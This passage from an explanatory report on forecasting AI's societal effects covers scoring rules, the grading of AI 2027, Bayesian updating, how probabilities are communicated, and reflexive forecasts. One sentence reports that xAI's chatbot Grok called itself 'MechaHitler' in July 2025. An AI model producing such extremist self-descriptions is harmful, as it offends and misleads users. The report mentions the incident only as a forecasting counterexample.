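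The median AI expert ended up putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Two groups of ideal reasoners who exchanged all their evidence should have moved closer together. The paper suggests that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. People very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. This evidence fits motivated reasoning by the worried side, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters'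 low forecasts are right. Someone might have good reasons to expect ordinary progress for a decade and disaster afterwards.

A pooled number for a group split like this can be useful even though almost nobody holds the view it describes. The mean of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.1%. Suppose half of the government's advisers in the running example give fast progress a 5% chance and would keep support weak, while the other half give it a 60% chance and would make support strong. At the mean of 32.5%, the best plan is the standby law. Neither half would recommend it, but it is a sensible hedge for a government that has no idea which half is right.

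The single figure leaves out how much the government would gain by learning which half of the advisers is right. With the costs from the earlier example, the standby law gains about 1.3 billion on average. If the government knew which half was right before choosing, it would gain 2.4 billion on average, so research into the disagreement could be worth up to 1.1 billion. The single figure would be the same if every adviser had said 32.5%, but there would then be no disagreement to investigate.

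### Scoring a probability

A *scoring rule* grades a probability once the outcome is known. Two are common, both written here so that a lower score is better. The *Brier score* is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Forecast of unrest | Brier, if unrest happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if unrest happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
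| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 15% | 0.723 | 0.023 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both rules are *proper*, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, at least when the forecast can't affect the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 15% expects a Brier score of 0.128 if she reports 15%, 0.144 if she reports 2%, and 0.33 if she reports 60%.

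The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on rare events. Suppose that 2 out of 100 possible disasters happen. A forecaster who gave each one a 2% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.0196, and one who gave each a 0% chance gets 0.0200. The Brier score barely separates them, while the logarithmic score gives the second forecaster an infinite penalty. Such a severe penalty is useful for catastrophes, though a single careless zero can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

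### What one upheaval can show

If the government publishes its 15.1% and serious unrest follows, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because events with a 15% chance do happen. Unrest would favour a forecaster who said 60% over one who said 15% by four to one, while calm would favour the 15% forecaster by about two to one. But neither outcome can show *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, because one country gives only one result by 2035. Even with 100 independent events that each have a 15% chance, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from 8 to 22 of them happen.

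Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Analysts can address this by attaching questions to each scenario that will have answers within a year or two. Suppose they think entry-level office hiring has a 0.6 probability of falling by at least 25% next year if AI progress is fast, and 0.2 if it is slow. With the weights of 0.4 for fast progress and 0.6 for slow, the overall probability of such a fall is 36% (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2). The analysts can score that forecast long before 2035. They could write similar questions about support payments and public opposition, then repeat them in other countries.

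People who forecast such questions well may still not forecast distant ones well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, whose outcomes are known. It found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the rest. The sample was poor for finding a link because superforecasters and experts in their own fields had nearly identical scores. Educated members of the public did much worse, at roughly the 3rd percentile of participants, so the scores could at least identify people who know little about forecasting.

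In the same data, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The median did slightly better than the first rule but not the second. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, and "nothing changes" would score just as well in the years before a revolution. Tests of forecasts of upheaval therefore need some questions where change occurred.

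### Grading AI 2027

Readers can check the many intermediate claims in a detailed scenario, even if it gives no probabilities. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the pace of *AI 2027* against what had happened by the end of 2025. For example, in the scenario a leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, about six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

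AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. Some of the results behind it are:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
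| How far AI speeds up AI software research ("uplift") | Steady increase | Behind |

The 65% depends heavily on grading choices. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The result for the length of coding task that AI can manage is either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, because the graph they originally published contained an error and differed from their model. According to a reply from the graders' side on Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticised the scoring, the result for uplift is low because the graders had mostly changed their minds about how high uplift was at the start, not about how fast it was growing.

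The authors judged most of their story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. This is weaker evidence because they were grading their own predictions, and some were easy. For instance, the passage about written specifications for AI behaviour was already true when the story came out. A more testable claim was that AI models in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors call this a potential counterexample because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it.

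By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from their dropping the older predictions from the test, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual progress had been well behind. The story's section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into a national effort, looked mostly wrong.

The pace is useful for adjusting dates. At 75% of the story's speed, AI that can replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The pace is much less useful for assessing probability, because a story can run on schedule for two years and then diverge. Whether roughly 20% was the right probability for progress this fast can't be judged from the grading.

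### From capabilities to social effects

Forecasters have a mixed record on AI capabilities. In the 2022 tournament they were far too cautious. These are the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
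| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, but perhaps only because they expected more from their own field. Experts on climate technology also expected more from theirs, and their forecast was less accurate. They predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI questions also provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because the same improvement in language models affected the outcomes of all four.

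Later forecasts missed in both directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the institute's median dates for advanced AI somewhat earlier, but not to adopt its experts' most extreme forecasts, which the benchmarks don't test.

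People can also predict the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected machines to match humans before 2030 generally predicted higher scores. But it points out that someone might predict the same scores and still expect a much later date, because they think the tests poorly measure the skills that matter.

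The link to social effects is weaker still. The same survey that overestimated the coding score underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* made similar errors. Benchmark scores were lower than in its scenario, and revenue was slightly higher. Its biggest error by August 2026 was predicting that many more people would name AI as an important issue. The survey its authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. They suspect it was a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but without a good measure nobody can grade the forecast, which makes it no better as evidence than a failed one.

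These are only a few cases, and revenue and public attention are very different from riots, but they suggest keeping separate records of forecasters' accuracy on AI capabilities and on societal effects. In the running example, an excellent record on capabilities is a reason to trust a forecaster on the 0.4 probability of fast progress. A record on strikes, benefit laws and protests would be more relevant to the 40% chance of unrest if support is also weak. Few people have both records, which is another reason to let different experts answer different parts of the question. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will include labour force participation in developed countries, so it should provide a better test of whether forecasters who are accurate about capabilities are also accurate about societal effects.

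### Updating the weights

When evidence arrives, *Bayes' rule* gives the new probabilities. Suppose entry-level hiring in the running example does fall by a quarter. The new probability of fast progress is

$$P(\text{fast} \mid \text{fall}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.36} \approx 0.67$$

The odds form is easier to calculate in one's head. A fall is three times as likely under fast progress as under slow, so observing one multiplies the odds of fast progress by three, from 2:3 to 6:3, or 2:1.

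| Scenario | Weight before | If hiring falls | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, weak support | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Fast progress, strong support | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Slow progress, weak support | 0.42 | 0.233 | 0.525 |
| Slow progress, strong support | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| Chance of serious unrest | 15.1% | 19.5% | 12.6% |

The chance of unrest rises only from 15.1% to 19.5%, despite fairly strong evidence for fast progress, because the chance of unrest is just 25% even if progress is fast. This calculation assumes that the fall in hiring is evidence about support or unrest only because it is evidence about the speed of AI progress. If unemployed graduates start protesting straight away, or the government rushes through a benefits law, the analysts would also have to revise the conditional forecasts.

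As the last column shows, the absence of a fall is also evidence, in this case for slow progress. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original forecast (0.36 × 19.5% + 0.64 × 12.6% ≈ 15.1%). A forecaster who already expects the next update to raise her probability should raise it now. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. In his view, most of those revisions were overdue because the companies had been describing their internal progress for months.

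### Choosing indicators

An *indicator* is an observation that analysts agree in advance to watch because its probability differs between scenarios. Hiring is a decent indicator because a fall is three times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, and it is uncertain whether hiring will fall. By the measure used earlier for choosing questions, learning the result would move the forecast of unrest by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.9 for learning the actual speed of progress. The result would also affect the decision. If hiring falls, the probability of fast progress becomes 67% and strong support remains the best plan, but if hiring holds up, that probability drops to 25% and the standby law becomes better.

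Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or substantially automating over half of AI research. They say yearly reviews would be too slow if progress is rapid. These triggers all concern capabilities, and a government worried about unrest also needs triggers for the social steps leading to it. Benchmarks make poor long-term indicators because AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading ones within two years, after which the scores can't distinguish one scenario from another.

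Analysts should write down how likely each indicator is under every scenario before they see the result. Otherwise they could easily decide afterwards that a fall in hiring was what slow progress would look like. They should also note other possible causes of each indicator. In a recession, for example, hiring might fall with a probability of 0.8 under fast progress and 0.6 under slow progress, so a fall would raise the probability of fast progress only from 40% to 47%.

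Counting the same evidence twice is probably the most common mistake. If advertised vacancies for junior staff also fall, and the analysts treat this as a separate three-to-one signal, the probability of fast progress rises to 86%. But vacancies and hiring largely measure the same thing, so the right figure is probably not much above 67%. Kokotajlo's August forecast has a subtler version of this problem. He extrapolated coding uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can manage, got nearly the same date from all three, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the forecasters concede in a footnote that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three independent teams had reached it.

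### When no scenario fits

Bayes' rule compares the scenarios in a set with each other, so it can't reveal that all of them are bad. Suppose that office hiring doubles in a year, and that analysts would have given this a probability of 0.002 under fast progress and 0.01 under slow progress. The calculation raises the probability of slow progress to 88%, which looks like a normal update, even though the event was very unlikely under both scenarios.

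A residual scenario can reveal this. Suppose the analysts had reserved 5% for worlds in which AI affects office work in some way they hadn't thought of, and guessed that a result this strange would have a 20% chance in those worlds. After hiring doubled, the probabilities would be 61% for the residual scenario, 35% for slow progress and 5% for fast progress. The 20% is little more than a guess, but even a 5% chance would have raised the residual scenario to 28%. A large residual probability is a sign that the analysts should write new scenarios instead of adjusting the old ones.

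However, an occasional surprise is normal. An analyst who watches 50 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of an extreme result, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Several surprises that point in the same direction, or one that contradicts the mechanism behind a scenario, are better reasons to rebuild the set of scenarios.

The running example has no residual scenario, so whatever happens will fit the definition of one of the four scenarios, even if that scenario's description is badly wrong. For example, AI might become cheap enough to do most office work while insurers refuse to cover companies that rely on it. This would count as fast progress but with few layoffs, whereas the analysts assumed many when they put the chance of unrest at 40%. They would need to split fast progress by whether companies use the technology, and re-estimate the chance of unrest for each part.

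When forecasters add a scenario after a surprising event, they should estimate what weight it would have deserved before the event and then update it once. If they give the scenario a high weight because it explains the event, and then apply Bayes' rule to the same event, they count the evidence twice. They should also keep the original scenarios and weights so that others can still score the earlier forecast.

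## Communicating a scenario set

Most people who use a scenario set never meet its authors, and many see only a headline or a chart. The government in the running example could publish its 15.1% chance of serious unrest as a number, a word, a graph or a story, and its choice can give readers very different ideas of the risk.

### What a reader needs

To use a set, a reader needs to know:

- the outcome, defined well enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened
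- the weights, or the reason for having none
- the residual scenario, or why the set doesn't need one
- the date by which the outcome would happen, and when the authors made the forecast
- the conditions, such as an assumption that the government won't respond
- how far the forecasters disagreed

Here is how three publishers handle this:

| | UK government's scenarios | *AI 2027* | Economists' survey |
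| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated status | "Not predictions" | A "best guess" that aims for "predictive accuracy" | "Precise, falsifiable predictions" |
| Outcomes | Scores from 1 to 5 on six factors | Events in a story, some with figures | Official measures, such as economic growth |
| Weights | None; likelihood is out of scope | None for the two endings | One for each of three scenarios |
| Residual scenario | None; the set doesn't claim to be exhaustive | None | Not needed, because a panel must pick one of the three |
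| Date | 2030 | Period by period, with 2027 in the title | 2030 and 2050 |
| Conditions | No policy response from the UK government | The endings depend on a committee's decision | Separate forecasts for rapid progress |
| Disagreement | Not shown | Mentioned in a footnote | 80% ranges, and separate results for each group |

The UK report is less consistent about its status than it appears in the table. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science writes that AI systems "will likely" be more autonomous by 2030 and that a few companies are "expected" to keep dominating the market. These are forecasts, and readers cannot tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%.

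The press can be more careful than its source. Financial Express told readers that the UK scenarios were not predictions, added its own disclaimer, and softened "will likely" to "could". But it organised the article around five changes that AI might bring rather than the five scenarios, so readers didn't learn that AI progress slows down in two of them.

### Words for probabilities

The IPCC publishes a table that gives each of its likelihood words a numerical meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as intended. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the table at any time, and the rest saw a range of numbers next to each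 word.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences had a confusing double negative, which may partly explain this. The result is still worrying for anyone who describes the probability of a disaster in words. If the government in the running example called its 15.1% chance of unrest "unlikely", it would be following the IPCC's table, but a typical reader might think the risk was twice as high.

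Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped less. Volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could mean. For these four phrases, only 6% of their ranges fell within the IPCC's, rising to 13.5% when volunteers had access to the table.

Budescu and other researchers later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with about 11,000 responses. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of participants understood the words as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when the numbers were shown alongside. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Budescu suspects that some participants answered with their own views about the climate even though the researchers had asked them not to. Readers could easily do the same with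 AI, since many already have strong opinions about it.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, also suggests changing what the words mean. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how Americans use the four phrases, then tested them on answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of the answers fit the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The test was fair because it used different people. However, broader definitions are less precise. If "very likely" starts at 80%, for example, a reader can no longer tell whether the authors mean 82% or 99%.

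One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need to change the wording, since none of the policymakers from 195 countries at a report's launch had seriously objected to it. But people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize it, so they have no reason to object. Putting a number beside the word, as in "unlikely (about 15%)", takes almost no effort.

### Stories, tables and charts

A story is easy to remember, but its details can make an unlikely outcome seem probable, as experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed. A table makes the weights easier to compare, though it usually gives a scenario weighted at 5% as much space as one weighted at 50%.

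The UK Government Office for Science draws a *radar chart* for each scenario. Each of the six factors has a spoke, with higher scores further from the centre, and a line joins the scores into a shape. Readers tend to judge the shape by its area, which depends on the order of the spokes. With three scores of 5 and three of 1, the area is about twice as large if the 5s are next to each other as it is if they alternate with the 1s. A large shape in these charts also doesn't mean a good or bad scenario, because a high score is good for security but bad for job displacement. The charts are useful for seeing how two scenarios differ on one factor, but a bar chart would show that too.

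A *fan chart* suits a quantity such as unemployment. It shows a central line surrounded by shaded bands that widen over time, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome. People can misread even a simple range. In a 2013 study by Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn, many people shown a drawn range for a single temperature thought it showed the day's high and low.

Fan charts can also hide the difference between scenarios. Suppose unemployment would be about 12% under fast AI progress and 5% under slow progress. With the running example's weights, the average is 7.8% (0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5), which matches neither scenario. A chart centred on 7.8% would draw readers' attention to one of the less likely outcomes.

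### The title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* disclosed at publication that 2027 was its modal year, not its median, but the disclosure was in a note in AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, which far fewer people see than the title. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median AGI forecasts at the time as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

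In the trade press, Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* described 2027 as the scenario's "central estimate". Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) called it the "prophesied AGI moment", though it also says the authors had found AGI by 2027 plausible. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* went furthest, claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, although humanity survives into the 2030s even in the scenario's worse ending.

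The mistake also distorted later news. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several reports, including the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, presented his revision as a delay to the apocalypse. According to the AI Futures Project, some newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo a date from the project's website that was based on Lifland's assumptions. The project accepts some blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

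### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a pathway of greenhouse gas emissions, published in 2011, in which carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100. Its developers chose it to represent the high end, around the 90th percentile, of scenarios without new climate policy (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). Many researchers and journalists nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the likely result if governments did nothing. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) found this label in frequent use. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) called the misuse of scenarios in climate research "pervasive and consequential".

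Readers were only partly to blame, since a paper by the pathway's developers had called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case". Hausfather and colleagues also blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The IPCC rejected the label in 2022, in a passage that the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes.

The error could mislead people in opposite directions. Scientific American reported a concern that unreasonable scenarios make climate targets look harder to reach than they are. Using RCP8.5 as the starting point also exaggerates later progress. Expected warming by 2100 has fallen by 1.7°C relative to RCP8.5, but Hausfather and colleagues think a fall of about 0.7°C, measured from the average of the older scenarios, is a better estimate. When researchers retired the pathway in 2026, President Trump announced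 that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong.

An extreme AI scenario could easily come to be treated as the likely outcome, as the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 often was. If researchers studying unemployment all used the UK government's Take-Off scenario because it produces the clearest effects, their readers might soon forget that nobody had called it likely.

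### The middle of three

Pierre Wack, who brought scenarios to Shell, warned in 1985 that when three scenarios differ along a single dimension, many managers treat the middle one as the baseline. In 1992 the IPCC published six emissions scenarios and recommended using all of them, but a middling one, IS92a, still became the standard choice in climate research.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with the UK scenarios, which group futures by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. "Continued" is in the middle and sounds like the default. Its position isn't evidence that it's the most likely of the three, although it may well be, as the middle scenario was for the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues. Authors who don't want to give weights can avoid the problem by using an even number of scenarios or varying more than one factor.

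### The median without its tail

The climate researchers' new medium scenario has a median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that scientists tend to give only the median. Someone designing a sea wall may need to know the chance of 4°C or more even more than the median.

The economists' survey reports the ranges, but its summary has a similar problem because it uses a single figure, which makes a very uncertain forecast look fairly ordinary. The summary converts the median growth forecast under rapid AI progress, 3.5% a year, into a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050. By the same arithmetic, the ends of the economists' 80% range, 1% and 7%, would produce an economy of roughly $30 trillion or over $120 trillion.

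### Do disclaimers work?

Caveats seem to help a little, and more when they are close to the claim they qualify. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their caveat about 2027 from a footnote to the introduction in November 2025, but the misleading headlines still appeared weeks later. The caveat reached the text of some articles. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian story, mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate, although its headline says that the end is coming later.

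Two experimental studies suggest that disclaimers may do little to change how readers interpret scenarios, though the evidence is indirect because neither study tested disclaimers on scenarios. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues found that readers understood probability terms such as "likely" more nearly as intended when the sentence included the numbers than when a separate table defined the terms. In 2006, Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that students picked up false facts from short stories just as often when they had been warned that the stories contained errors.

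Most disclaimers also leave out how likely the scenario is. "This is not a prediction" gives readers nothing to believe instead, and "one of many possible futures" is true of a scenario with a weight of 40% and of one with a weight of 0.1%. "We think there is about a 20% chance that AI progresses at least this fast" is a better disclaimer, because a journalist who shortens it will probably keep the number. Authors could also put the scenario's status in the title, since that is the part most likely to be repeated. *AI 2027: A Fast Scenario*, for example, would have been harder to misread.

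### The running example in two forms

The government could publish its forecast as a table that shows what would happen, on average, in 1,000 futures:

| Situation at the end of 2030 | Futures with serious unrest by 2035 | Futures without | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, weak support | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Fast progress, strong support | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Slow progress, weak support | 42 | 378 | 420 |
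| Slow progress, strong support | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| All | 151 | 849 | 1,000 |

It would also need to print the definitions of fast progress, strong support and serious unrest underneath.

For people who won't read a table, it could publish this paragraph:

> We estimate a 15% chance, or about 1 in 7, that riots and protests will kill at least 100 people in at least one year from 2031 to 2035. The three experts we asked gave estimates of 2%, 15% and 60%. The risk is highest, at 40%, if AI can do most office work by the end of 2030 and people who lose their jobs get little support. We think there is a 20% chance of that situation. We have not estimated how much the risk would fall if support were better.

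Both are honest but incomplete. The table clearly shows that calm is more likely than unrest in every row, but not that the experts disagree. Its exact counts make rough guesses look like measurements. A minister could also mistake the first two rows for proof that strong support prevents unrest.

The paragraph deals with those problems but mentions only the worst scenario. It leaves out that 51 of the 151 futures with serious unrest, about a third, involve slow AI progress, so readers could reasonably assume that the country is safe if progress is slow.

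## How a published forecast can change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect called *reflexivity*. For example, a finance minister who reads that riots are likely may raise payments to displaced workers. A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes its own outcome more likely, and a *self-defeating* one makes it less likely.

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a bank run. A sound bank can repay any of its depositors but not all of them on the same day, because it has lent out most of their money. If enough people hear a rumour that the bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and fails. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts if people act on it. If engineers predict that a dam will burst in the next flood and the owner lowers the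 water level, the dam survives and the engineers seem to have exaggerated the danger.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people act on them, which makes them wrong. Suppose an economist announces that wheat will be scarce next year. Farmers plant more of it, and there is no shortage. The economist could allow for the extra planting and announce a milder shortage, but farmers would react to that forecast too.

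Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, showed that this chain of reactions can end. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, explains that they relied on fixed-point theorems, which mathematicians had recently made popular. For a single probability, the argument is short. Let $r(p)$ be the probability of the event after a forecaster publishes the forecast $p$. The forecast is correct if

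$$r(p) = p$$

A forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*. Suppose that publishing a forecast of $p$ makes the event's probability $r(p)$. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the resulting probability can't be lower than the forecast, and if she publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So if $r(p)$ changes continuously with $p$, the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%.

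This proves that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can learn from repeated trials, even without knowing how people react. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so 100 times as many trials cut it to about a tenth. That could work for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but a government facing its first wave of AI layoffs has only one trial to learn from.

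### Three reactions to the same forecast

Suppose AI progress in the running example is fast, and strong support causes the chance of serious unrest to fall from 40% to 10%. The right forecast then depends on how people respond to it.

In the first case, a higher forecast makes the government more likely to introduce strong support. The probability that it does so is twice the published forecast, reaching certainty at 50%. For forecasts up to 50%, the chance of unrest is therefore

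$$r(p) = 0.40 - 0.30 \times 2p = 0.40 - 0.60p$$

Suppose the chance of unrest is 40% if the government does not react to a forecast, and the government's reaction lowers that chance by 0.6 percentage points for each point in the published forecast. The fixed point, meaning the forecast that is still accurate after publication, is 25%, because 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.25. A forecaster who ignored the reaction would publish 40%, and the chance of unrest would fall to 16%. If she then published 16%, the government would do less to prevent unrest, and the chance would rise to about 30%. Further revisions would bring her closer to 25%.

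Now suppose the government provides strong support if the forecast exceeds 30% and weak support otherwise. Any forecast above 30% leads to a 10% chance of unrest, and any other forecast leads to a 40% chance, so no single published number is correct. The 1954 result doesn't apply because the government's reaction jumps at 30%.

In the third case, the government does nothing, but the public panics if the published forecast is 30% or higher. Shops close, employers leave and rival groups arm themselves, which raises the chance of unrest from 10% to 50%. A published forecast of either 10% or 50% would therefore be correct.

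| Reaction | Chance of unrest if the forecast is 10% | If it is 25% | If it is 40% | If it is 50% | Correct forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government responds gradually | 34% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 25% |
| Government responds above 30% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | None |
| Public panics from 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% and 50% |

The threshold case can have a fixed point if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose she thinks it could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, with every value equally likely. As her forecast rises through that range, the government's chance of acting rises steadily instead of jumping. The fixed point is 28%: the government then has a 40% chance of acting, and the chance of unrest is 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.28. She would have to calculate this in advance, because revising by trial and error would take her from 40% to 10%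 and back.

Perdomo's results allow another solution, which is to choose the forecast at random. If many similar countries had a threshold of exactly 30%, the forecaster could publish 30% for a random two-thirds of them and 31% for the rest. Unrest would follow in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 30% overall, so her forecasts of "about 30%" would look well calibrated. But anyone who checked the two groups separately would see that both forecasts were badly wrong. Publishing 31% everywhere would be less accurate on average but would cut unrest to 10%. Perdomo makes a similar point in general terms, showing that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the differences between cases.

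The panic case also raises an ethical problem. The forecaster can't use evidence about layoffs and public anger to choose between publishing 10% and 50%, because either would prove correct and her choice determines the outcome. Most people would want her to publish 10%, but a forecaster who adjusts her numbers for the public good will soon lose the public's trust. In the first two cases, she could publish separate forecasts for weak and strong support, which would remain correct whichever the government chose. Separate forecasts wouldn't prevent a panic, because frightened people may look only at the higher number.

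### The Citrini episode

The main test case for AI so far is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay about unemployment that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on Sunday 22 February 2026. Citrini wrote it with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to further layoffs. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. AI-built competitors also undercut software companies and middlemen such as the delivery firm DoorDash. By June 2028, US unemployment is at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. The authors call the economy's output "Ghost GDP" because the income from it goes to the owners of computing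 power rather than to ordinary consumers.

On the Monday after publication, US shares fell. These are the changes that Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* and its *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026) report for that day and the next:

| | Monday 23 February | Tuesday 24 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | +0.8% |
| Dow Jones | −1.7% | +0.8% |
| Nasdaq | −1.1% | +1.1% |
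| IBM | −13.1% | +2.7% |
| American Express | −7.2% | −0.3% |

Commentators disagreed about what caused the selling. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the essay the primary reason. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that it "may have played a role".

Several other things happened at the same time. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and he responded by threatening new ones. Tensions with Iran were rising. Trading Economics attributes IBM's fall to new coding tools that Anthropic had announced. Investors were also selling shares in companies that AI might harm before the essay came out. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) describes a 1.6% fall in the S&P 500 on 12 February, ten days before the essay's publication, which was larger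 than the fall on 23 February.

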